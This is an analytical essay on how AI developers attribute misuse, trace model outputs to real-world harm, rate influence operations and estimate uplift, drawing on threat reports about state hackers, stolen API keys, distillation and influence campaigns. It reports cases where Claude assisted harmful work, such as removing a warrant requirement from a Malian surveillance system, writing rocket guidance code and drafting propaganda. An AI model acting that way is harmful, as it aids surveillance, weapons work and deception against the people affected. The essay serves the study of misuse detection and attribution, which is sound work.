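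Investigators also used to treat technical skill as a sign of state backing. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that skill no longer works as a sign, because AI lets criminals and lone activists run attacks that once required a skilled team. Attribution therefore depends more on the choice of targets, but a hacker trying to frame Russia could choose Ukrainian ones.

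### Iranian officials, a contractor and freelancers

The Iranian users hid their location when they registered but repeatedly told Claude where they worked, naming the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi and the Bina Cultural Observatory. Anthropic also found the institutions' branding on documents and confirmed several people's roles from public sources. Account telemetry further supported the link for the Bina official.

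An impostor could invent all the statements and copy a logo. But these accounts hid that they came from Iran, which an impostor trying to frame Iran would have had little reason to do, and channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards spread some of the content. This is the strongest attribution of the four, because several kinds of evidence agree and the employers are state bodies. Anthropic says each user worked "within or on behalf of" an institution, so some may not have been employees.

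In the Syrian case, a user who worked in Chinese and didn't know Arabic used Claude to contact people with possible access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The user offered money for information about the units, and Claude translated the replies as they arrived. Anthropic described the operation as aligned with the Chinese government. It had low confidence that the user was a contractor for state security rather than part of a state agency.

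The evidence of government involvement is circumstantial but fairly good. The user looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China, and Anthropic argued that only China's domestic security agencies could help exploit that connection. The user also drafted bids and brochures to sell surveillance systems to government offices, which is more typical of a supplier than of an agency. However, a company might collect intelligence first and look for a buyer afterwards. The low confidence level reflects uncertainty about the user's relationship with the government, not about the attempted recruitment, which Anthropic could read in the logs.

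The Russian drone developers claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence, the Advanced Research Foundation and the National Technology Initiative. Anthropic could not verify this and judged them to be a small freelance team, not a state entity. It linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which contained only ordinary freelance work. Those eight were probably among the best evidence that the developers were freelancers, but an investigator looking only for weapons work would have ignored them.

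The team trained its targeting software on combat footage from Ukraine and marked Russian equipment as friendly. This shows which side the drones were meant for, but not who paid for them. Start-ups exaggerate their backing to impress partners, and freelancers might list a grant they have only applied for. To establish who paid, Anthropic would need a contract, a payment record, or confirmation from someone at the funding body.

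### When the account belongs to a victim

An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request so that the developer knows whom to bill. If someone steals the key, the thief's requests appear under the customer's name, so the developer bills the customer for them and might also blame the customer for any misuse.

In spring 2026, the hacker GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. Anthropic reports that the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacker found keys that Anthropic's customers had accidentally left in public software, and mixed the attack requests with the owners' normal traffic. The hacker tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. One target lost about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

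The billing records would have led an investigator to several innocent companies. The content of the requests is a better clue if it is very different from the owner's normal use. When a shop's customer-service bot begins writing code to break into a political party's website, someone else is probably using the shop's key. The difference is much less obvious if the owner is a security company that tests websites. The owner can help by checking whether its own systems sent the requests.

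Stolen keys also make it harder to tell how many people are involved, since one hacker can look like many customers and several hackers can share one key. Anthropic's heading for the case refers to "hacktivists", but the text describes a single French-speaking actor. Anthropic does not explain how it determined that only one person was involved, though a custom search engine built from the stolen data may have helped link the activity.

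A company that misused a model could claim that someone had stolen its key, and the developer would have to take the claim seriously because such thefts happen. For example, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### Who was copying Claude?

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers often legitimately distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to train a rival model, and the company accuses several Chinese developers of doing so on a huge scale through fake accounts.

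In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude (Fortune, 2026). MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and DeepSeek for 150,000, according to *Anthropic says DeepSeek, other Chinese AI firms scraped Claude*. In June, Anthropic told two US senators about another campaign, which it blamed on operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen (*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Reuters, via Euronext).

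The September report gives much larger figures. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran for the whole of the stated period.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Activity that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | Collecting Claude's reasoning to train Qwen models; using Claude for AI research |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | Passing customers' requests to Claude and saving some of the answers |
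| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | Passing on requests from selected users of coding tools |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Collecting Claude's reasoning and using Claude to clean it up |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Replaying customers' conversations through Claude |

The totals cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Not every exchange was a training example, because some of the companies also used Claude for other work, such as checking data or writing software.

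Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns to specific companies with high confidence. It published much more about what the accounts did than about how it knew who ran them. For Alibaba, it described two pools of fake accounts, an instruction repeated in every request, and the use of Claude to develop Alibaba's internal training systems. The last could be very strong evidence, since an outsider would rarely have a company's internal code. But Anthropic did not publish the code or the staff details that would let a reader check.

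Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the companies used the same reseller networks. Attributing every request in the pool to Alibaba would therefore overcount Alibaba's requests. Anthropic presumably used the content of the requests to separate them, but it did not explain how.

Anthropic's February announcement included slightly more evidence of identity. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised the announcement, Anthropic matched technical data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That is better evidence than a Chinese network address, although the summary doesn't show how close the match was.

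Timing was part of the case against MiniMax. Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A developer copying Claude would want the newest version, but so would a reseller's ordinary customers. The shift therefore supports the attribution only if Anthropic had other reasons to connect the accounts with MiniMax.

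In September, Anthropic added that MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company. Anthropic found it telling that the reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's. However, any reseller in China might specialise in American models, since customers there can get Chinese ones directly. Anthropic did not disclose what connects the shell company to MiniMax, which would be the important evidence.

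A model's answer about its own name is poor evidence of deliberate copying. *Kimi Identifies Itself as Claude When Asked What It Is* describes a conversation in which Moonshot's model called itself Claude. Moonshot could have forwarded the request to Claude, or it could have trained Kimi on text that Claude wrote. But *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* (Gjorgjievski, 2026) reports that Claude sometimes calls itself Qwen when users ask in Chinese. Gjorgjievski thinks the most likely causes are stray text in the training data and sensitivity to the prompt, possibly along with misrouted requests.

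The accused companies have said very little. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* found no public response from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax in February. In June, Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters or the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. A company facing possible sanctions has good legal reasons to say nothing, so this silence isn't an admission.

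The Global Times instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, another Chinese AI company. He called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Both points could be true, but neither addresses the allegation that Alibaba used thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic does compete with these companies, and in September it also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

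In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency also accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation. The Next Web reports that their advisory named six firms and that Beijing rejected the claims. The agencies' accusation would be strong confirmation if they had gathered their own evidence, but much weaker if they relied on what American developers told them.

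One government claim also goes further than Anthropic's published evidence. In July, the White House alleged that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's September report says that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed over ten days went to Opus, a different model, and doesn't mention Fable in that case. It says that Zhipu was the company that targeted Fable, and that Zhipu gave up because of the safeguards. The White House may have had other information.

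### Users who didn't know they were using Claude

When Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' requests, Claude received them from the companies rather than from the people who wrote them. In such cases, the usual evidence can badly mislead an investigator. For example, a request written in Russian, containing passwords for a Russian government database and sent through a fake account, would look like a Russian official secretly using Claude, even if one of these companies had sent it.

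Anthropic found that an IT operator working with data from an agency of Russia's Ministry of Defence had sent requests to DeepSeek, which passed them to Claude. The content of the requests was good evidence of who wrote them, but not of who had opened the account or chosen the model.

In another case, a user who Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military uploaded surveillance records about one person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The user thought they were asking Kimi, but Moonshot had chosen to use Claude, apparently without telling them. Claude did process a surveillance request, but it would be misleading to say that the Chinese military had adopted Claude.

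Anthropic could tell these users apart from the companies because it had linked the accounts to Moonshot and DeepSeek by other means. Before making that link, an investigator could have mistaken each customer for a separate threat actor, or thousands of unrelated people for a single user. Banning the accounts may not affect the customers, because DeepSeek could answer their next requests with its own model, which they thought they were already using.

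## How can a developer tell whether an output was used in the world?

A developer may know exactly who ran an account but not what happened to the text after the user copied it. Anthropic can read the plans and drafts for an influence operation, but it loses sight of the operation once it is live. A social media company usually notices an operation only when the posts are already circulating, though it can then count the views and see which accounts posted. Tracing a text from the prompt to its readers requires someone to connect Anthropic's records with the platform's.

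### Five kinds of evidence

The table ranks evidence of use by how firmly it usually ties a particular output to a particular use, starting with the strongest.

| Evidence | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with published text | Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, posted text identical to Claude's | The user may have pasted in a text that was already public |
| Near match | RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, ran headlines slightly different from Claude's | Two writers may have worked from the same announcement |
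| Confirmation from a victim or platform | The FBI warned the public about a scam whose operators used ChatGPT | It may confirm the scam without showing which messages the model wrote |
| Signs in later sessions | Rocket engineers in Yemen asked Claude why a test had failed | Users choose what to mention |
| The user's own claims | A Malaysian platform's dashboard showed millions of views | Users may exaggerate to impress customers or managers |

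The exact matches come from Anthropic's investigation of four accounts that prepared material for Russian state media (GTG-24015). One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, had Claude turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian articles. A post made with Claude appeared unchanged on a Telegram channel associated with Sputnik and received about 2,000 views. Another user wrote captions, tickers and voiceover scripts for a state-owned broadcaster, which aired at least one of them.

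Two people are very unlikely to write the same forty-word post independently, so an exact match of that length almost proves that the logged text and the published text are connected, but it doesn't show which came first. In the Central African case, the operation exported posts from Telegram channels to copy their style. A search for all the text in such a conversation would find those posts online, even if nobody had published anything Claude wrote. Investigators therefore have to check that the output is older than the post. They also need to be careful with short texts, because any newsroom might write "Parliament approves budget".

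Near matches are harder to judge. An editor at RIA Novosti may have changed a few words of Claude's headline, or a journalist who read the same announcement may have written something similar. Shared mistakes can help settle the question. If the material the user pasted in has the right date, but Claude's version and the published article have the same wrong one, the article almost certainly came from Claude's version.

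Counting matches can exaggerate how often people used the model, because five matching articles might all come from one output. Other pro-Kremlin publications copied the RIA Novosti article, and the former editor's stories ran in several outlets so that they would look independently confirmed.

Anthropic had high confidence that Russian state outlets published and broadcast Claude's text, but it could not determine what share of their output had passed through Claude. Without knowing that share, Anthropic could infer little from the size of an outlet's audience about how many people saw Claude's work. If a channel shows 300 captions in a day and Claude wrote three of them, someone else wrote most of the captions its viewers read.

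Victims and authorities can confirm that an operation reached people. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes scammers, very likely in Cambodia, who posed as lawyers and as an FBI unit and offered to recover people's losses from earlier scams. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public warnings. These warnings are good evidence that the scam was real because they don't depend on what the scammers told ChatGPT, but they don't show which messages ChatGPT wrote.

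The scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets. When a scammer pastes in a target's reply, the developer can tell from the log that an earlier message arrived and that somebody answered it. A developer usually can't observe an operation once it is live, but operations that depend on conversation are an exception. The Syrian recruitment case was another exception, because Anthropic could read both sides of the approach. For this kind of operation, a later session can be better evidence that an output was used than a near match.

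For another scam, OpenAI had to rely mainly on the scammers' own figures. A fake dating agency targeted young men in Indonesia, and its staff had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. The scammers' inputs suggested that they were working on hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, but it introduces the case by saying the network was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". Some targets may never have paid, or may have paid less than the scammers hoped. Still, the gang used these reports to manage its staff, so it had some reason to keep them accurate.

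Figures from a company that sells influence are less trustworthy, because the company has a reason to show customers large numbers. Anthropic linked a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections (GTG-84005) to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The user built dashboards with Claude Code to track likes and views, and the dashboard for one senior official's account recorded figures in the millions. Anthropic could not verify them.

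Even if the dashboards' figures were accurate, Anthropic could learn very little from them about the Malaysian public, because they tracked likes and views generated by the platform's own fake accounts. The platform had about a thousand fake accounts on X, and its users could set how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic could not separate the artificial views from real ones, though X might be able to.

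### What a search can and can't show

A post that matches a model's output proves that somebody published the text, but not that anybody read it or changed their mind because of it. In an operation that OpenAI called "Fish Food", some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, so the writing probably explains little of the difference. OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more. A developer that has matched posts to its model's outputs, as OpenAI did with posts opposing data centres, therefore still has to look up the audience of each one.

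People can also view an output without being influenced by it. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact*, which compares six frameworks for studying disinformation, separates potential impact from effective impact. Researchers can estimate potential impact from digital traces such as views and shares. Effective impact means changes in what people believe or do, and researchers often need to study the people themselves to show that a campaign caused those changes. For example, 2,000 people who already distrusted Moldova's government might read an article attacking it without changing their beliefs.

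When a search finds no match, its value depends on how likely it was to find one. Let u be the chance, before the search, that someone used the output, and d the chance that the search would find the output if someone had used it. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that someone used it is

u(1 − d) ÷ [u(1 − d) + (1 − u)].

Suppose there is an 80% chance that an output was used, before anyone looks for evidence. If the user was writing for a public Telegram channel that investigators can search almost completely, they might have a 95% chance of finding the output if it was used. Finding nothing would then lower the chance of use to about 17%. If the user was writing messages for private WhatsApp groups, investigators might have only a 5% chance of finding them, and finding nothing would lower the chance of use only to 79%.

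In the Bangladeshi case (GTG-54006), a search for Claude's text would probably not have found it. According to Anthropic, one person in Gaibandha District used 29 Claude accounts to invent news that favoured the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising. A program requested the material in batches, each with 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, or about 100 batches.

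Other software then turned the text into audio and video for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. The user was targeting rural viewers with limited literacy, so the words mostly reached them as speech. An ordinary text search wouldn't find words spoken in a video, and a livestream may leave no recording. Anthropic found videos on several channels that matched the operation's output, but could not trace all of the output to a channel. The unmatched stories may never have been used, or they may have gone out in a broadcast that nobody saved.

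### The Breakout Scale

Once investigators have found the posts, they usually want to describe how far the operation spread. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, published with the Brookings Institution in 2020. *The Breakout Scale* sorts operations by whether they stay on one platform and whether they stay in one community. Nimmo added examples in an essay for a collection of guidance for investigators by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), and defined a community as a group of like-minded people who share a source of content, such as a Facebook group or a local newspaper.

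| Category | What the operation has done | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | Spread in one community on one platform | Twitter bots that retweet only each other |
| Two | Spread in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually without engagement |
| Three | Spread in several communities on several platforms | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up its content in 2020 |
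| Four | Broken out of social media into the mainstream press | A Los Angeles Times article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Won amplification from a celebrity or politician | Jeremy Corbyn, then Britain's opposition leader, presenting leaked documents that Secondary Infektion had planted |
| Six | Triggered a policy response or other concrete action, or called for violence | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that a covert operation had organised |

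The lower categories depend on how many communities an operation reaches, not how many people. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category One if its posts reach only people who already agree with it. An operation with far fewer readers could reach Category Three if those readers belonged to different communities on different platforms. Uncritical news coverage can lift an operation to Category Four, even without endorsing its claims, because it brings them to a new audience.

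The definition of Category Six has changed slightly. Taken literally, the 2020 version would give the highest rating to a call for violence that nobody read. In the essay for Jackson and colleagues, Nimmo instead required an operation to cause a direct effect or pose a credible risk of one. A credible risk requires both the intent and the apparent ability to cause the effect, so generic threats would not qualify.

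He also recommended rating a long campaign moment by moment. Spamouflage was in Category Two most of the time, but one video reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers. A single rating for the whole campaign would hide either its usual failure or its occasional success.

Nimmo wrote that the scale measures potential impact, and that measuring an operation's actual impact on a society would take much larger sets of data and later analysis. In his view, an operation fails if nobody sees it, but being seen doesn't guarantee success. Anthropic claims more for the scale than Nimmo did, introducing it as a way to "accurately evaluate the impact" of each operation.

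*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale works for campaigns that try to go viral but is limited for operations that don't need wide exposure. It quotes Anthropic's 2025 statement that investigators needed new frameworks for operations that build relationships and join communities. Anthropic still relied on the scale in September 2026.

In one of its cases, people working for the Iranian opposition group MEK had an AI agent copy a real activist's writing style from about 8,400 Telegram posts, then hold political conversations with his contacts. They also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 people. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two. That may be the right category for how far the operation spread, but a person inside Iran who talks politics with an impostor takes a serious risk, however few others the impostor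 contacts.

### Are the ratings consistent?

Anthropic gives a reason for each rating, so readers can compare the reasons with Nimmo's definitions.

| Operation | Rating | Anthropic's reason | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts | One | Stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | Yes |
| LKM's fake news websites | Two | Stayed on its own websites and X accounts | Yes |
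| Malaysian platform | Two | Several platforms, no breakout | Yes |
| MEK | Two | Several platforms, through its own media and amplifier accounts | Yes, if its broadcasts reached mainly supporters |
| Bangladeshi network | Three | Matching videos on several channels and platforms | Only if the channels had separate communities |
| UAE-linked operation | Three | Several social media platforms | Not on this reason alone |
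| Iranian institutions | Three | Several platforms, including channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards | Only if those channels reached other communities |
| Central African radio | Four | Daily radio broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets | Yes, if the outlets were independent |
| Russian state media | None | | |

Anthropic's classifications of the Malaysian and Bangladeshi operations are hard to reconcile. Both operations used several platforms, and Anthropic found no evidence that either had spread beyond its own accounts or the accounts that carried its videos. Anthropic put the Malaysian operation in Category Two for that reason, but it put the Bangladeshi one in Category Three.

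The higher rating could be right if the Bangladeshi videos appeared on channels that belonged to other people and had their own followers, but the operator might equally have run all the channels. Anthropic does not report who owned them, so its published evidence supports Category Two but does not rule out Category Three.

The UAE-linked operation's rating has a similar problem, because an operation that uses several platforms but doesn't reach several communities is Category Two by definition. Some of the operation's about 300 fake influencer accounts may have attracted real followers from different groups, but Anthropic doesn't give that as its reason for the rating.

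OpenAI applied the definition more fully to the fake Israeli institute that it traced to Russian operators, because it considered who was reading the posts as well as how many platforms carried them. It found the operation's posts on five platforms and put it at the lower end of Category Three because there were "some indications of breakout to authentic audiences". Most posts had few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. These follower counts aren't conclusive, since followers can be fake.

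Anthropic's categories are also inconsistent about broadcasting. The MEK operation distributed material through television, satellite and shortwave radio, and Anthropic kept it in Category Two because these were the group's own media. The Central African operation also used a station on its own side, Radio Lengo Songo, which the Wagner Group had created and funded, but Anthropic put that operation in Category Four. Local news outlets also picked up its material, which may justify the difference, since that would be a real breakout if the outlets were independent. The daily radio broadcasts that Anthropic lists first would not justify Category Four unless MEK's broadcasts also counted toward it.

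Anthropic gave the Russian state-media case no rating. This is understandable, because the scale measures how far planted content spreads beyond the accounts that planted it, and a state broadcaster already has an audience. A Category Four rating would suggest that the press had been deceived, when the outlets knew whose position they were promoting. But readers who compare cases by category could overlook this one, for which Anthropic had the best evidence of publication.

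A difference of one category can affect what investigators do. In his essay for Jackson and colleagues, Nimmo suggested that investigators might keep watching a Category One or Two operation until they are confident who is behind it. He considered Category Three a tipping point, where it may be best to warn the platforms before the public so that news coverage doesn't spread the content further. He also wanted investigators to publish their ratings so others could review them. For the Bangladeshi network, a reviewer would need to know who ran the channels and how many people outside the operation shared the videos.

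### Did anyone deliver the UN testimony?

In the UAE-linked case (GTG-84002), Claude wrote two speeches for the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council. They were meant to sound like independent Sudanese testimony and not mention the UAE. Anthropic describes the testimony as "delivered" in its overview of trends, but does not confirm this in its case study.

The two are hard to reconcile. "Delivered" could describe the kind of text, meaning testimony written for a live session, but few readers would take it that way, because the same sentence in the overview lists other things that users had really done, such as cloning an activist's account. It is also unlikely that the two people gave the speeches and Anthropic merely couldn't confirm that the right diplomats were listening. A speech in the Council chamber would have been the most important fact in the case, and Anthropic would surely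 have reported it in the case study.

The overview probably reported a plan as something that had happened. The case study is more detailed and more cautious, so it is the better source unless Anthropic publishes evidence of the speeches. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) reports that the operation used Claude to generate testimony on Sudan, which the evidence does support.

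Anthropic may be able to find out fairly easily whether Claude's text was delivered. The UN webcasts the Council's public meetings, and Anthropic had the text, the speakers' names and the session number. If either person read out the text, the recording would match it exactly or closely. If neither of them spoke, or they said something quite different, Anthropic could report that it had checked and found no delivery, which would be much more informative than saying it cannot confirm one. Anthropic doesn't say whether it looked at the recordings.

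The operation's other outputs would be harder to trace. The user compiled files on members of the European Parliament, journalists and UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan, and prepared several documents for senior UAE officials. If an official read this material offline, an investigator would find no evidence of it online.

Anthropic observed that accounts on X posted near-identical graphics under the hashtag #SudanIslamists on 4 June 2026. The similarity is good evidence that the accounts were coordinating. To show that the accounts were using Claude's work, Anthropic would have to match the posts with an output, and it doesn't report having done so.

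### A rocket test and a surveillance system

Engineering work seldom leaves searchable public text, so a developer depends more on what users reveal when they come back. The weapons cell in northern Yemen (GTG-87001) was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of over 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Anthropic reports a field test only for the guided rocket, and the engineers came back to Claude because that test apparently failed.

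The engineers' return is good evidence that a launch took place, since they had little reason to invent a failure and then ask for help with it. It is weaker evidence about Claude's part in the failure. Claude had helped write guidance software, but a rocket can also fail because of its motor or a loose cable, and Anthropic doesn't report the cause.

The engineers came back because something had gone wrong. If the test had succeeded, they might have had no questions, and Anthropic might not have learned about it. A developer that relies on returning users will therefore tend to hear about more failures than successes. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell put a working weapon into service, but this is only mildly reassuring, because the ban ended the sessions in which such evidence might have appeared.

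The consultant in Mali produced a system that other people could run without returning to Claude. According to Anthropic, the consultant built the system, Lakana 360 (GTG-50027), for the state intelligence service, and it covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can recognise a person's voice even if they change SIM cards. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes an intelligence file on any phone number.

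The system's deployment means that someone put Claude's work into operation, although Anthropic doesn't explain how it confirmed the deployment. The deployment doesn't show how the intelligence service has used the system. The system can reach 25 million SIM cards, but the number of people whose files an officer has opened could be very different.

Anthropic also cites reports by the US State Department and Human Rights Watch that Malian security services have detained and abducted opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society. These reports are a good reason to worry about what the service might do with Lakana 360, but they don't show that it used the system to find any of those people. A local model writes the files, so Anthropic has no record of whom they concern. To find out, an investigator would need the system's logs, a witness from the service, or a victim whose case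 file contained its output.

### What does "disrupted" mean?

Anthropic's September report describes almost every operation as "disrupted". In the section on weapons, Anthropic defines this as banning "every account we could link to the actor", and adds that doing so "shut down the whole operation". A developer can tell from its own records which accounts it closed, but not what the people behind them did afterwards.

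The Yemeni case contradicts the second part. After the ban, the cell still had its offline simulation toolkit, rocket hardware, engineers and presumably the code Claude had written. The ban stopped the cell from using the accounts Anthropic knew about and may have slowed the work considerably, but Anthropic could not observe whether the programme ended.

Anthropic was more precise about Mali, where it did not count the deployed system as disrupted. The system may gradually become less useful to the intelligence service if the consultant needed Claude to fix faults or add features, but if it already works well enough, the ban may make no difference to the people it monitors.

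Anthropic also says that it disrupted LKM's network of fake news websites "early, before it could build an authentic audience". By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It registered its websites in mid-2025 and was publishing coordinated articles by 11 September. The report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the network had nearly three months or more to find readers. "Early" therefore seems to describe the size of the audience more than the age of the operation. The wording also implies that the ban prevented an audience from forming, but the lack of much observable engagement with 8,913 articles might mean that the network would not have built one anyway.

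A developer could test such claims by watching the operation's public accounts after a ban. If accounts that had posted 50 times a day stopped, the ban probably interrupted their supply of text, at least for a while. If they kept posting at the same rate, the operators had probably found another source. Anthropic's influence cases don't include this comparison. It would take little work for the operations whose accounts Anthropic had already identified, though the result would be unclear if a social media company removed the accounts in the same week.

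Investigators would also have to allow for posts that users had scheduled in advance. The Bangladeshi operator scheduled YouTube videos a month or more ahead, using a separate program that ran on another company's service. Videos made from Claude's stories could therefore have kept appearing for weeks after Anthropic closed all 29 accounts. Anthropic shared its indicators with the platforms that carried the videos, but doesn't report whether the platforms took the channels down.

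## Can a developer tell how much its model added to the harm?

Even a developer that has traced a user's outputs to a victim knows only what happened with the model's help. To measure uplift, it also has to estimate the harm the same person would have done without the model.

### The missing comparison

The French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties (GTG-50029) broke into at least 14 organisations while using Claude. Suppose the hacker would have broken into three without any AI and 12 with the best open-weight model. AI as a whole would then have added 11 victims, but Claude only two.

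If H(x) is the harm a person would do using option x, the two quantities are:

uplift from AI = H(Claude) − H(no AI)

uplift from Claude = H(Claude) − H(best other option)

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm was caused "with AI versus without AI", which is a sensible measure of how much AI has changed hacking. A developer deciding whether to tighten its safeguards also needs to know the uplift from its own model, because a blocked hacker may switch to another one. But if four companies offer equally good models, each can truthfully say that its own made no difference by that second measure, even if the hacker could have done very little without any of them.

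A log can help establish H(Claude), but it doesn't record the alternatives. The right alternative to compare against has also changed. In an earlier account of its biology trials, Anthropic argued that researchers should compare AI with the most accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet. For a hacker in 2026, the most accessible alternative to Claude is probably another model.

Developers get some hints about what users would have done without their model. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, and the campaign went ahead, so ChatGPT's help with the plan evidently wasn't essential. The operator of the chikungunya platform could already send requests to a rival model but returned to Claude within days of a ban, which suggests that Claude was more useful to the operator than the rival. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, tried more than a dozen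 ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed. People who go to that much trouble for a tool usually think it is better than the one they have, though they may be wrong about how much it would help.

### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic judges how much a model helps hackers by its effect on the speed, scale and depth of their attacks. Depth appears to cover both how far attackers get into a victim's systems and how much specialist knowledge they can use. For each measure, Anthropic can observe what the attackers did but has to infer what they would have done without AI.

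| Measure | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours | How long they would have taken without AI |
| Scale | GTG-50020 attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days | How many it would have attacked with ordinary scripts |
| Depth | GTG-50029 used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented WordPress flaw | Whether the hacker could have developed it alone |

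Anthropic can time an attack fairly reliably when an agent carries it out, because the agent's commands pass through Anthropic's service. But a break-in may be quick more because the victim was badly protected than because the model was good. Investigators could get a rough baseline from how long attacks on similar victims took before coding agents existed.

Large numbers can also come from ordinary software. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys with TruffleHog, an existing tool. Once someone has built such a system, it can process another million apps without a language model. If Claude helped build it, the uplift was the programming time saved, and the number of apps is weak evidence of that.

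The count is more informative when a model does each step. Google observed the hacking group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test attacks on them. Google thought the resulting collection of attacks would be impractical to manage without AI. That seems plausible, but it is still an expert's estimate of what the group could have done without AI.

Depth requires the most inference, because it depends on the attacker's own skill. Someone who asks Claude what a basic error message means probably couldn't have fixed the error alone. But an expert may give instructions as vague as a beginner's to save time. Biographical details can mislead too. The two identified members of the Hunan hacking group were undergraduates, which makes them sound like beginners, but one had already interned at a security company.

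Two other measures are easy to mistake for uplift. One is the share of an attack that AI carried out by itself, which Anthropic estimated for GTG-1002. A model might do nearly all the work on an attack that its user could have managed without it, and Anthropic notes that people directed every step of several of its most serious cases. The other is technical progress, which Anthropic charted for the Russian drone team as "weapons development uplift". The chart shows which stages of development the work covered and how close it came to a working system, but the team might have made some of that progress without the model.

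### Did hackers become more efficient or more capable?

In October 2025, OpenAI concluded that threat actors were adding AI to their existing methods and found no evidence that its models had given them new offensive capabilities. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, described the effect as "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to the US television station WPTV. Eleven months later, Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals.

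These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI was asking about new abilities and Anthropic was mostly writing about labour. Anthropic agrees that none of its hacking cases depended on an entirely novel technique. Suppose an attack takes 5,000 hours of skilled work. A lone hacker can't realistically do that much work, even if they know how to do every step. A model that cuts the work to 500 hours makes the attack possible without giving the hacker a new technique. OpenAI could call this a gain in efficiency and Anthropic could call it a collapsed labour gap, and both would be right. They might still disagree about how many hours AI saves, which neither company has measured.

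OpenAI also used a strict test for novelty. In the case of a Russian-speaking malware developer, it asked whether ChatGPT had provided anything the user couldn't have found in public sources. Most programming knowledge wouldn't count as novel under that test, even if it would take years to learn. Under the same test, OpenAI might have found little novel capability in GTG-50029's campaign apart from the WordPress attack.

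The companies also examined different kinds of use. The malware developer asked ChatGPT for pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI's models didn't run any of the attacker's tools, and OpenAI couldn't verify what happened outside its service. But Anthropic could watch agents break into networks. OpenAI may have found less uplift partly because it saw less of each attack.

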